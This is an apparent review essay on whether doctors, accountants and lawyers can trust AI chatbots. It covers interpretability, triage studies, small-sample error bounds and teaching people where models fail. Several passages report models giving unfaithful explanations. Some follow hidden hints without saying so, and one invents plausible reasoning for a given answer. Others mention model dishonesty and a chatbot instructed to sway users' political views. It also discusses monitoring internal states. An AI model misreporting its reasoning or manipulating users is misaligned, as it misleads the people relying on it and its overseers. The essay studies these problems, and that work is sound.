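Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, share the worry that much of this research has had little practical effect, but they think it can have more. They would judge a finding by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. By that standard, some true findings are of little use to a doctor. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3.3-70B, a fairly large open model, processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. An engineer may be able to use this finding, but it won't change what a doctor tells a patient.

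Orgad and colleagues give better examples. Researchers can find out whether a clinical prediction relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details by copying internal states from one run of a model into another. A doctor who learned that a tool had this problem could warn the patients it affects. Other researchers have used internal states to estimate how uncertain a model is, or to flag words that are probably false while the model is still writing. One team built a dashboard showing what a chatbot had inferred about its user, and participants valued it for helping them spot biased behaviour. Chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from the internal states of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human.

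Marking doubtful words would probably help the person being advised most, because the marks appear on screen even when the adviser isn't there. A tenant, for example, could see that a statute cited in his letter to the landlord may be invented. But he would need to know how often the marks are wrong, and he might be too trusting of mistakes that aren't marked.

Some of the examples depend less on interpretability research than they seem to. In one, radiologists felt able to rely on a system that used GPT-4 to extract information from medical reports. People could inspect the system without reading GPT-4's internal states because its developers had combined GPT-4 with hand-written rules. A doctor can also change a chatbot's inputs to check whether it treats patients differently by race, as Babic and colleagues suggest.

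Orgad and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In one benchmark, rewording the instructions or training the model further often steered it better than methods based on its internal states. They also grant that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that they beat simpler alternatives. Most methods need access to a model's weights, which the companies behind the most powerful models usually keep private. People outside the field also rarely have the skill to use these methods.

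### Reading a large model's unspoken steps

Anthropic can examine its models' internal workings because it has access to their weights. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on two other Claude models. They calculated how a slight change to each number in an earlier layer would change the numbers in the last layer, and averaged the results over a thousand varied prompts. They used these averages to find, for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce it at some later point. They can use these patterns to turn an internal state into a ranked list of words.

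In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list of words read from the model's internal activity, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the pattern helped to produce the answer.

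In another example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realising it is dangerous. The words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the list while the model was still processing the message. A doctor would welcome this in her patient's chatbot, but the warning helps only if it reaches the answer, and in Qwen the information about a hazard often didn't.

In the spider experiment, the researchers also turned a right answer into a wrong one, and they knew which concept to swap. To correct a mistake about someone's blood results, software would first have to detect the mistake and then find the right concept to replace the wrong one.

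The method also misses a lot. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. After the researchers removed the most active ones, the model could no longer do most multi-step reasoning, but it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. A routine explanation of an anion gap might therefore barely show up in the patterns. The method reads one token at a time, so "anion gap" would at best appear in pieces. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and they don't claim the method is enough on its own to monitor a model for dangerous plans.

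In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of language models, reports that he reproduced the original paper's core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the method to give auditors ideas, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. If a professional auditor can only treat the method's word lists as leads, a patient could hardly rely on them to decide whether an answer is safe.

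### Asking the model how it reached an answer

A doctor who can't inspect a chatbot's internal workings can still ask it why it gave an answer. The reasons it gives may be wrong because, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains, the model produces them in a further calculation that starts from the finished answer and may not draw on whatever led to it. A chain of thought is more likely to be informative if it comes before the answer, because the answer can depend on it. Researchers call either kind of account faithful if it matches what produced the answer.

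*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify which of several texts a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. One model used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, some of which said it had treated enthusiasm for sport or a grammatical slip as a sign of youth. This model described the bias most fluently and also showed it most strongly in its judgements. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether a pupil wrote an essay may get a similarly thoughtful explanation of an error, but should not expect its next judgement to be any better.

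The medical evidence is thin. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted individual steps from chains of thought on multiple-choice questions. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer on their own, and deleting steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. Some of the other 90% may still matter, because if two steps contain the same fact, deleting either one changes nothing. The review found no medical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries this comparison outside medicine, using the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found.

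A correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. The accountant who tried 30 old questions on a tax chatbot can count the correct answers, but even if the reasons looked sound, she can't assume that the chatbot used them or that it will get the next question right for the same reasons.

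In a common test of faithfulness, researchers put a hint to the answer in the question. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often follow the hint without mentioning it in the chain of thought. A patient may unwittingly give a chatbot such a hint. If she writes that her sister blames dehydration, the answer may lean towards dehydration while the reasoning discusses only her sodium. Some researchers object to the test, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

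*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. An accountant could therefore give more weight to the written steps of a long depreciation calculation, which she can also check, than to a paragraph defending a simple yes or no. Some developers have warned that the reasoning text of newer models is becoming less informative, so she shouldn't assume that such steps will stay as faithful.

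Studies of models' internal states have found that models describe their own workings accurately in some cases and inaccurately in others. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku inventing plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. Dehaene and Naccache also note that when the researchers asked a model to add numbers, its description of its method had little to do with how it had reached the sum. In 2026, however, Gurnee and colleagues inserted the pattern for "lightning" into a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed anything, and it correctly named lightning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions against reading too much into a model's ability to describe its internal states, an ability that may simply follow from how the network is built.

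A model's account of itself can still help people predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers made it easier to predict how they would behave on other questions, and helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to a text would alter their decision, and larger models more often named a change that did. However, when researchers prompted models to work from a rationale, their proposed changes looked more human but were less faithful.

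An adviser can run a rough version of this test herself. Suppose a chatbot tells an accountant that a client can deduct the cost of a home office. She asks which facts would change the answer, and it names employment status. In several new chats, she then describes the same client as an employee instead of self-employed. If the answer changes as the chatbot said it would, she can use what she has learned about its behaviour in her advice; otherwise, she knows to ignore its explanation. *Position* (2026) describes a more formal version for researchers, who change the factors presented as decisive in a model's chain of thought and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

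The company's documentation is a better source than the chatbot for questions about the product, such as whether it stores what patients type. The chatbot's reply may be out of date or wrong.

### What an adviser can use now

The doctor advising the patient with the blood results can't use this research to check whether today's answer from ChatGPT or Claude is right. She has no access to the models' weights and couldn't do much with them if she did. But she can learn from the research that a model may contain the information it needs and still give a wrong answer. For example, a chatbot may explain a drug interaction correctly when a patient asks about it, but overlook the same interaction in her list of medicines.

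Advisers who help a clinic, firm or school choose a tool can also ask the supplier whether any software monitors the model's internal states, what kinds of error it catches, how often it raises false alarms, and who responds to them. A supplier that only builds on another company's model may not know, which is worth finding out before anyone signs a contract.

Developers can do much more, such as tracing individual answers, running monitors on every conversation, and retraining a model when they find a fault. Training may work better than adjusting a finished model. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect on its decisions, and it then behaved dishonestly less often in tasks without interruptions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain their own behaviour can keep their explanations accurate even as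 it changes. If companies trained commercial chatbots this way and outsiders confirmed the results, asking a chatbot for its reasons would become more worthwhile.

For a doctor advising a patient, the most useful result would be a successful trial of a monitor on a chatbot that patients already use. Researchers would collect new questions from patients, have doctors judge the chatbot's answers, and count how many serious mistakes the monitor caught and how many good answers it wrongly flagged. They would also compare the monitor with cheaper checks, such as having a second model review each answer, and find out whether patients act on the warnings. If the monitor did well, the doctor could recommend the chatbot with the monitor switched on based on the trial, though she would still not know how either works.

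To satisfy a doctor who insists on knowing the mechanism, a company would have to attach to each answer a verified trace of how the chatbot produced it, in terms the doctor can check. The trace might show that the chatbot's reassurance depended on the patient's bicarbonate and sodium, and hardly at all on her remark that she felt fine. Researchers would have to show that such traces stay correct when patients phrase questions in their own way. Until they can, the doctor will have to advise against every general chatbot, even for questions it usually answers well.

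## Whether test results and experience carry over to the person advised

An adviser who can't reliably trace how an AI tool reached each answer has to rely on tests that used other people's questions or on her experience with questions she typed herself. When she recommends the tool, she assumes it will do about as well for a patient or client at home. That may not be true even if the tool works as it did in the test.

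### The same tool among different people

Suppose a dermatologist is deciding whether to recommend an app that labels photographs of moles "suspicious" or "harmless". Researchers who tested it in a specialist clinic reported that it flagged 90% of people with skin cancer (its sensitivity) and cleared 90% of people without it (its specificity). A patient whose mole is flagged will want to know how likely the app is to be right, which also depends on how common skin cancer is among the people who use it.

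| Per 1,000 users | 5% have the condition | 30% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 50 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 270 |
| Missed | 5 | 30 |
| Don't have the condition | 950 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 70 |
| All alarms | 140 | 340 |
| Alarms that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| All-clears that are wrong | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |

In the clinic, where family doctors have already picked out the worrying moles, perhaps 30% are cancerous, and about four in five of the app's alarms are right. Among patients at home, the share of moles that are cancerous might be 5% or lower, and at 5% two in three alarms are false. The app is the same in both places, so a complete account of how it works wouldn't reveal this difference. But its all-clears are more reliable at home.

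The same arithmetic applies to a program that detects AI-written essays. Suppose a teacher tries it on a class in which 30% of students used AI, then recommends it to a colleague. If only 5% of the colleague's students used AI, most of those the program flags will be innocent.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, but they may not. Patients take photographs in bad light, and the cancers that reach a specialist may be larger and easier to recognise. An adviser can redo the table with her own estimate of how common the condition is, but someone has to test the app in patients' homes to find out how much its accuracy drops there.

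### What happens when lay people ask the questions

With a chatbot, the answer also depends on what the person types. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might point to. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to decide what to do and name the conditions behind their decision. Some consulted one of three language models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service.

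Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At the time, a doctor's patient would have done at least as well using the NHS website as consulting one of these models.

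The transcripts show where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred when users described their symptoms to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message left out something the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. Models also misread what people wrote. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor who had tried that question once and received the right answer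 would have had no reason to suspect that similar wording could produce the wrong one.

Participants lost at least as much accuracy after the model had named a relevant condition, when they chose their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did not do much better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that the AI had seemed "pretty confident". A patient who follows the common advice to tell the chatbot everything would still have trouble telling which suggestions are correct.

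The comparison may be a little unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists more conditions has more chances of being correct. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill may take more care, or may be too frightened to do so.

Tests without human users did not predict how well people would do with the models. On multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real participants, and did well on different scenarios. An adviser therefore can't estimate how people will do by taking an exam score,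 or the results of a company's trial with simulated patients, and subtracting something for human error.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have since released much better models. People with medical training can benefit from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that 101 American physicians handled consultations better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But a physician knows which facts to type in and can recognise a bad suggestion, so these two results don't show whether a patient would gain as much from the same model. They also don't show whether 2024 models would have helped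 physicians nearly as well.

Patients may also be poor judges of a chatbot's answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians who rated answers to patients' questions saw clear differences between chatbots, while ten lay people rated all the chatbots favourably. The groups were tiny, but a doctor should not take her patients' satisfaction with a chatbot as much evidence that its answers were good.

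*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes part of the problem to when testing starts. Most tests begin with a well-formed question, but a patient begins with a vague complaint, which the doctor turns into a well-formed question by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A lawyer does similar work when a client complains that his landlord won't fix the boiler and she asks whether he is a tenant or a lodger. If she types the question into a chatbot, she will probably include that fact without noticing, but her client may leave it out.

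### The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergencies

According to NDTV, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its product for health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of it the next month. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its 960 answers with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned. ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels, but it overrated 65% of the non-urgent cases and underrated 52% of the emergencies, for example by recommending an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

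A doctor who saw only the headlines might tell patients that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed that this figure came from only four of the 60 test cases, the ones where "go to the emergency department now" was the single right answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 33 of the 64 versions of these four cases. The 33 included 28 asthma versions, or 88% of them, and five ketoacidosis versions, or 16%.

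Fraile Navarro and colleagues also objected to the format. Ramaswamy's team required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. Patients don't impose such rules. To find out whether the rules mattered, the critics ran the same 60 cases on six leading models, varying the wording of the case and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could write freely. Two of the six models then converted the free answers into letters.

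| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right urgency, all 60 cases | Underrated, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the emergency figure was three times as high in the third row as in the first. Every free-text answer that was rated too low was one level too low. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The judging models had to score the main recommendation, so they tended to rate this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

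Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the paper, which used different cases, that more natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they have since withdrawn that as a general claim. They also acknowledge that a model may give different advice when it has to answer by choosing a letter, so the experiment can't show how much of the change is due to scoring alone.

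Their reply shows that the 52% figure is a bad guide to emergencies in general, but not that ChatGPT Health is safe. They could not test the product itself, which was unavailable in Australia. Whatever the format, the six models mostly underrated the urgency of the asthma case that described only symptoms. That result is hard to interpret because the physician who audited the answers did not share the original team's view that the asthma patients had to go to the emergency department, so there was no agreed standard for judging the models.

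In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The auditing physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, and a reader with medical training would probably know what to do with them. But a patient with ketoacidosis who reads "go if your ketones are high" has to find a way to measure them, or remember that being unable to measure them is also a reason to go. Bean's participants often did badly at this stage, when they had to turn a chatbot's suggestions into a decision. Neither Ramaswamy's test nor the reply included any patients, so neither shows how often a doctor's own patients would end up in the right place.

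### What thirty correct answers show

Advisers can run their own tests. For example, an accountant might type 30 old client questions into a tax chatbot. If it answers all 30 correctly, the result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, even though she may feel that the chatbot is close to perfect.

If the chatbot's true error rate is p, and each question is an independent draw from the questions clients ask, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^30. This chance drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. With any higher error rate, she would have seen at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 9.5% the 95% upper bound. It is roughly three divided by the number of questions, here 3/30 or 10%. To get the bound below 1%, she would need 299 questions without a mistake. If the chatbot makes one mistake in 30, the bound rises to about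 15%.

Both assumptions behind this calculation are optimistic. Questions are not independent if they test the same thing. If her 30 questions cover ten topics with three questions each, and the chatbot gets each topic either entirely right or entirely wrong, she has only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26%. The 64 answers about asthma and ketoacidosis have the same weakness, since they came from four cases. Her questions may also be unrepresentative, because she chose ones whose answers she had already confirmed, and these are probably easier than the ones she is still unsure about.

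The bound also covers only what the chatbot writes, since the accountant reads the answers herself. To learn how a client would use the chatbot, she could give a page describing a client's situation to a colleague who knows no tax, such as the receptionist. He would question the chatbot in his own words and then write down what he would put on the tax return. Five such sessions are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they would show her which facts people leave out and which warnings they skip.

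### Doctors who trusted the label

People don't always learn from experience, even when all the evidence is in front of them, so an adviser's long experience with a tool may not make up for a small test. The ABA relies on experience in its opinion when it suggests that a lawyer may need to check a tool less if her experience with it has been good.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as much less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

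The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70 and 20, but they gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. A favourable attitude to AI made no significant difference to how they prescribed.

The physicians' own treatment decisions helped to hide the fault. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would think the AI was right. She could have exposed the mistake by comparing the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only, or by treating both groups equally often.

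This excuse is weaker in a second experiment, with 118 other physicians. There, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians withheld it from about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, and would have seen about 13 of those recover without it. They still rated its effectiveness at 47 for that group and 68 for the other, when both ratings should have been zero.

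Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and doctors generally should not abandon an established classification because of a few dozen patients. They might have done better with a familiar disease and a full medical history. But when they were asked to rate the drug itself at the end, after 60 results, they missed that it was useless. Lay people had made the same mistakes in the team's earlier experiments.

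These physicians also got prompt and complete feedback, which advisers rarely do. A doctor who believes that a chatbot explains blood results well but handles medicines badly will recommend it only for blood results. Any patients who report back will tell her about blood results, so she won't learn whether she is wrong about medicines. She could find out by testing the chatbot equally often on both kinds of question.

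### When the company updates the model

All of this evidence concerns a particular version of a tool. In June 2026, four months after Ramaswamy's test appeared, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the default model in free ChatGPT now did about as well as the company's most advanced models on OpenAI's own health evaluations. If so, a doctor who tried the free version that spring judged a weaker model than the one her patients had by summer. Updates may have made Ramaswamy's worrying results out of date, and they can make reassuring results out of date too.

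A new version with a higher average score can still get some questions wrong that the old version got right. In an invented example, the old version got 100 of 1,000 tax questions wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong. The new version may have corrected 70 of the old mistakes and made 30 new ones. A client who has asked the same type of question for a year without trouble could now get a wrong answer, and her accountant's good experience with the tool would make both of them slower to notice.

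Test results from an old version would keep some of their value after an update if companies reported the share of answers that went from right to wrong. The new version's error rate can't be higher than the old error rate plus that share. If the accountant's bound for the old version was 9.5%, and the company showed that 3% of answers to similar questions had gone from right to wrong, her bound for the new version would be 12.5%. The company can easily measure this by running both versions on the same questions. Without that figure, the accountant has to repeat her 30 questions after each update, which she can only do if she knows the update has happened.

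Some findings should last longer than others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect their exact percentages to go out of date but the effect of the format to remain. Bean and colleagues' findings about people may also last, since an update to ChatGPT doesn't change what patients think is worth mentioning. But a new version could make up for what patients leave out by asking better questions.

### How to measure what gets lost

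Researchers could start by repeating Bean's experiment with current chatbots and a wider range of people. Patients, medical students and doctors would work on the same scenarios, some with a chatbot and some without, and the researchers would also give the full scenarios directly to the chatbot. This would separate the effect of a better model from that of a better-informed user. If patients with a chatbot now did nearly as well as the chatbot alone, a doctor could mostly trust ordinary test results. If they still did no better than people with a search engine, she could ignore most of the scores that companies publish.

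The dispute over triage needs a test in which the chatbot can ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same facts if it asks for them. They consider this the most important experiment still missing. It would show whether a chatbot asks about ketones, but not whether a frightened patient would answer correctly or act on the advice. Researchers would still need real people to test that, because simulated patients predicted the behaviour of real ones badly in Bean's study.

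In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are currently better at it. Researchers could test this by asking patients who contact a clinic to describe their problem to a chatbot before a nurse assesses them as usual. They would record what the chatbot advised, what the patient would have done as a result, and what the doctor eventually found. Few callers have an emergency, so the study would need thousands of patients to measure how often the chatbot misses one. It would also show how many false alarms the chatbot raises among actual callers.

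Repeating such studies over several versions of a chatbot would show whether the gap in performance between the chatbot alone and people using it stays roughly constant. If it did, an adviser could use tests of a new version alone to estimate how well people would do with it. London's rule that a system should be used only for validated tasks could then also limit who uses it for each task. For example, a chatbot might be approved to explain blood results to patients but to suggest diagnoses only to doctors.

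Other professions could begin on a smaller scale. A university law clinic could ask tenants in its waiting room to draft a letter to their landlord, with half the tenants using a chatbot and the other half using the clinic's printed guide. Lawyers who didn't know which tool each tenant had used would count the legal mistakes and correct them before any tenant sent a letter.

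## Whether people can be taught where a system fails

A doctor can learn from test results how often a chatbot is wrong, but a patient using it at home needs to know when to doubt it. If the mistakes cluster in certain kinds of question, the doctor could tell the patient which kinds to take elsewhere. Researchers use the term "failure pattern" for a group of cases in which a system is wrong unusually often. A doctor can teach a failure pattern without knowing what causes it, but somebody has to find it first, and the patient has to recognise it in her own questions.

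### Early experiments

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested "behaviour descriptions", which are short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. Each of 225 people spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and a description whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly, such as two similar species of woodpecker. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 95% of ordinary cases, 40% of one weak group and 20% of the other.

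People who saw the descriptions did better on the reviews and the birds than people without any AI, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on either task than that of people who saw only the AI's answers. On the satellite photographs, where people were right about 90% of the time unaided, the descriptions made no significant difference. The woodpeckers provide the clearest evidence that descriptions help people override the AI's mistakes. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people with no AI, but people who also saw the description did not.

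People who are told where an AI fails may still not correct for it. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review is either genuine or fake, anyone who read that figure could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. People improved mainly on the ordinary ones, where they relied more on the AI, which was sensible because it was 95% accurate on them. But a doctor who names two of a chatbot's weak spots may likewise lead her patient to trust its other answers more, whether or not they are reliable.

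The software in this experiment also pointed out which cases belonged to a group where the system performed poorly. A patient at home would have to notice this herself.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people, before they used an AI, when to rely on it. Their software searched for the kinds of case in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each kind. In the team's earlier work, participants had to describe the patterns themselves, and only half did so correctly.

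After the lesson, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads with an AI's help. They were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who had the AI but no lesson. A similar lesson made little difference when other participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They scored 74.4% with the lesson and 75.0% without it.

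People who doubted the AI had a better alternative on the photographs than on the exam questions. On the photographs, people alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, so anyone who ignored the AI could rely on her own judgment. On the exam questions, people alone scored 52.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 72.9%. If, hypothetically, GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of questions in its weakest subject and a participant would have been right on 45%, she would still do best to follow it, so knowing about the weakness could not raise her score. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the gap in accuracy between people and GPT-3.5 was one reason for the result, and that GPT-3.5's explanations, some of which already expressed doubt, were another.

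A patient has an option that the participants lacked, because she can ask her doctor.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lesson on exam questions had failed. They judged a pattern by its coverage, which is the share of all the system's errors that fall within it, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers within it divided by the number of right ones.

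Suppose a tax chatbot answered 1,000 client questions and got 100 wrong. An accountant finds two possible patterns in the errors: questions about income from abroad and questions that mention any deduction.

| | Income from abroad | Any deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 60 |
| Right answers | 30 | 440 |
| Coverage | 30/100 = 0.30 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Error ratio | 30/30 = 1.0 | 60/440 = 0.14 |
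| Errors left if clients avoid these questions | 70 in 940 (7.4%) | 40 in 500 (8.0%) |

The accountant should teach the pattern about income from abroad, although it covers only half as many of the chatbot's errors as the pattern about deductions. The chatbot gets half of the questions about income from abroad wrong. It gets 12% of the deduction questions wrong, which is hardly worse than its overall rate of 10%. Clients who stopped using it for income from abroad would give up 30 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. If they stopped using it for deductions instead, they would give up 440 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. The answers they still relied on would also be wrong slightly more often than if they had stopped using it for income from abroad.

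The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, at which a third of the answers are wrong, but they accept that a quarter may be enough in medical diagnosis.

An accountant who tries only 30 questions will probably not discover the pattern. Each question has a 3% chance of being about foreign income and getting a wrong answer, so she has a 40% chance of seeing no such mistake (0.97^30). Even if she saw one, a single mistake wouldn't show her a pattern. Someone with many more answers, such as the developer or a professional body that collects its members' tests, has to look for it.

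### Why the lessons did so little

Stringham and colleagues then looked for patterns in real models' errors on 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labeled with the skill it requires. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such skill, accounting for 11.2%. So failure patterns exist, but a person who had learned GPT-4o's one pattern would still meet almost nine in ten of its errors without warning. Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more patterns.

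Automatic methods did not find these patterns reliably. The team tried four and had another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the resulting descriptions matched the known patterns. Descriptions rated 4 were usually good enough to teach from, but those rated 3 often left out something important. The simplest method, showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. Mozannar's method never scored above 3.25. The people who gained nothing on the exam questions may therefore have learned poor descriptions.

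The usual way of measuring success may also have hidden a benefit of teaching. Mozannar and colleagues counted how often people answered correctly with the AI's help. But a person can know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still use its answer because she can't work out a better one. Stringham and colleagues reused Mozannar's exam questions and descriptions, but asked people whether they would use the AI for each question and checked whether that was a good decision. After the lesson, 18 of 20 participants were better at deciding when to use the AI.

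This measure suits advice well, since a doctor mainly wants her patient to know when not to use the chatbot. But the study is weak. It had no control group, and participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The team had first tried recruiting people online, but even after rewriting the instructions, it trusted only two of six trial participants to have understood the task.

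The results also varied by subject. The share of good decisions rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. A patient could make the opposite mistake. If her doctor tells her not to rely on a chatbot for drug interactions, she may not realise that a question about grapefruit juice and her cholesterol tablets is about a drug interaction. The doctor would do better to give two or three examples in a patient's words and tell her to ask the pharmacist those questions instead.

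### Brief warnings and lessons on how models work

A doctor who has no list of a system's weak spots could still give a general warning or explain how a language model works. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that either approach can make people harder to persuade.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political topic with a language model instructed to change their view. Some first read a few sentences warning that such models make mistakes and that people can also prompt them to persuade or to present evidence selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), though the effect was small in absolute terms, at about two points on a 100-point scale.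 Telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

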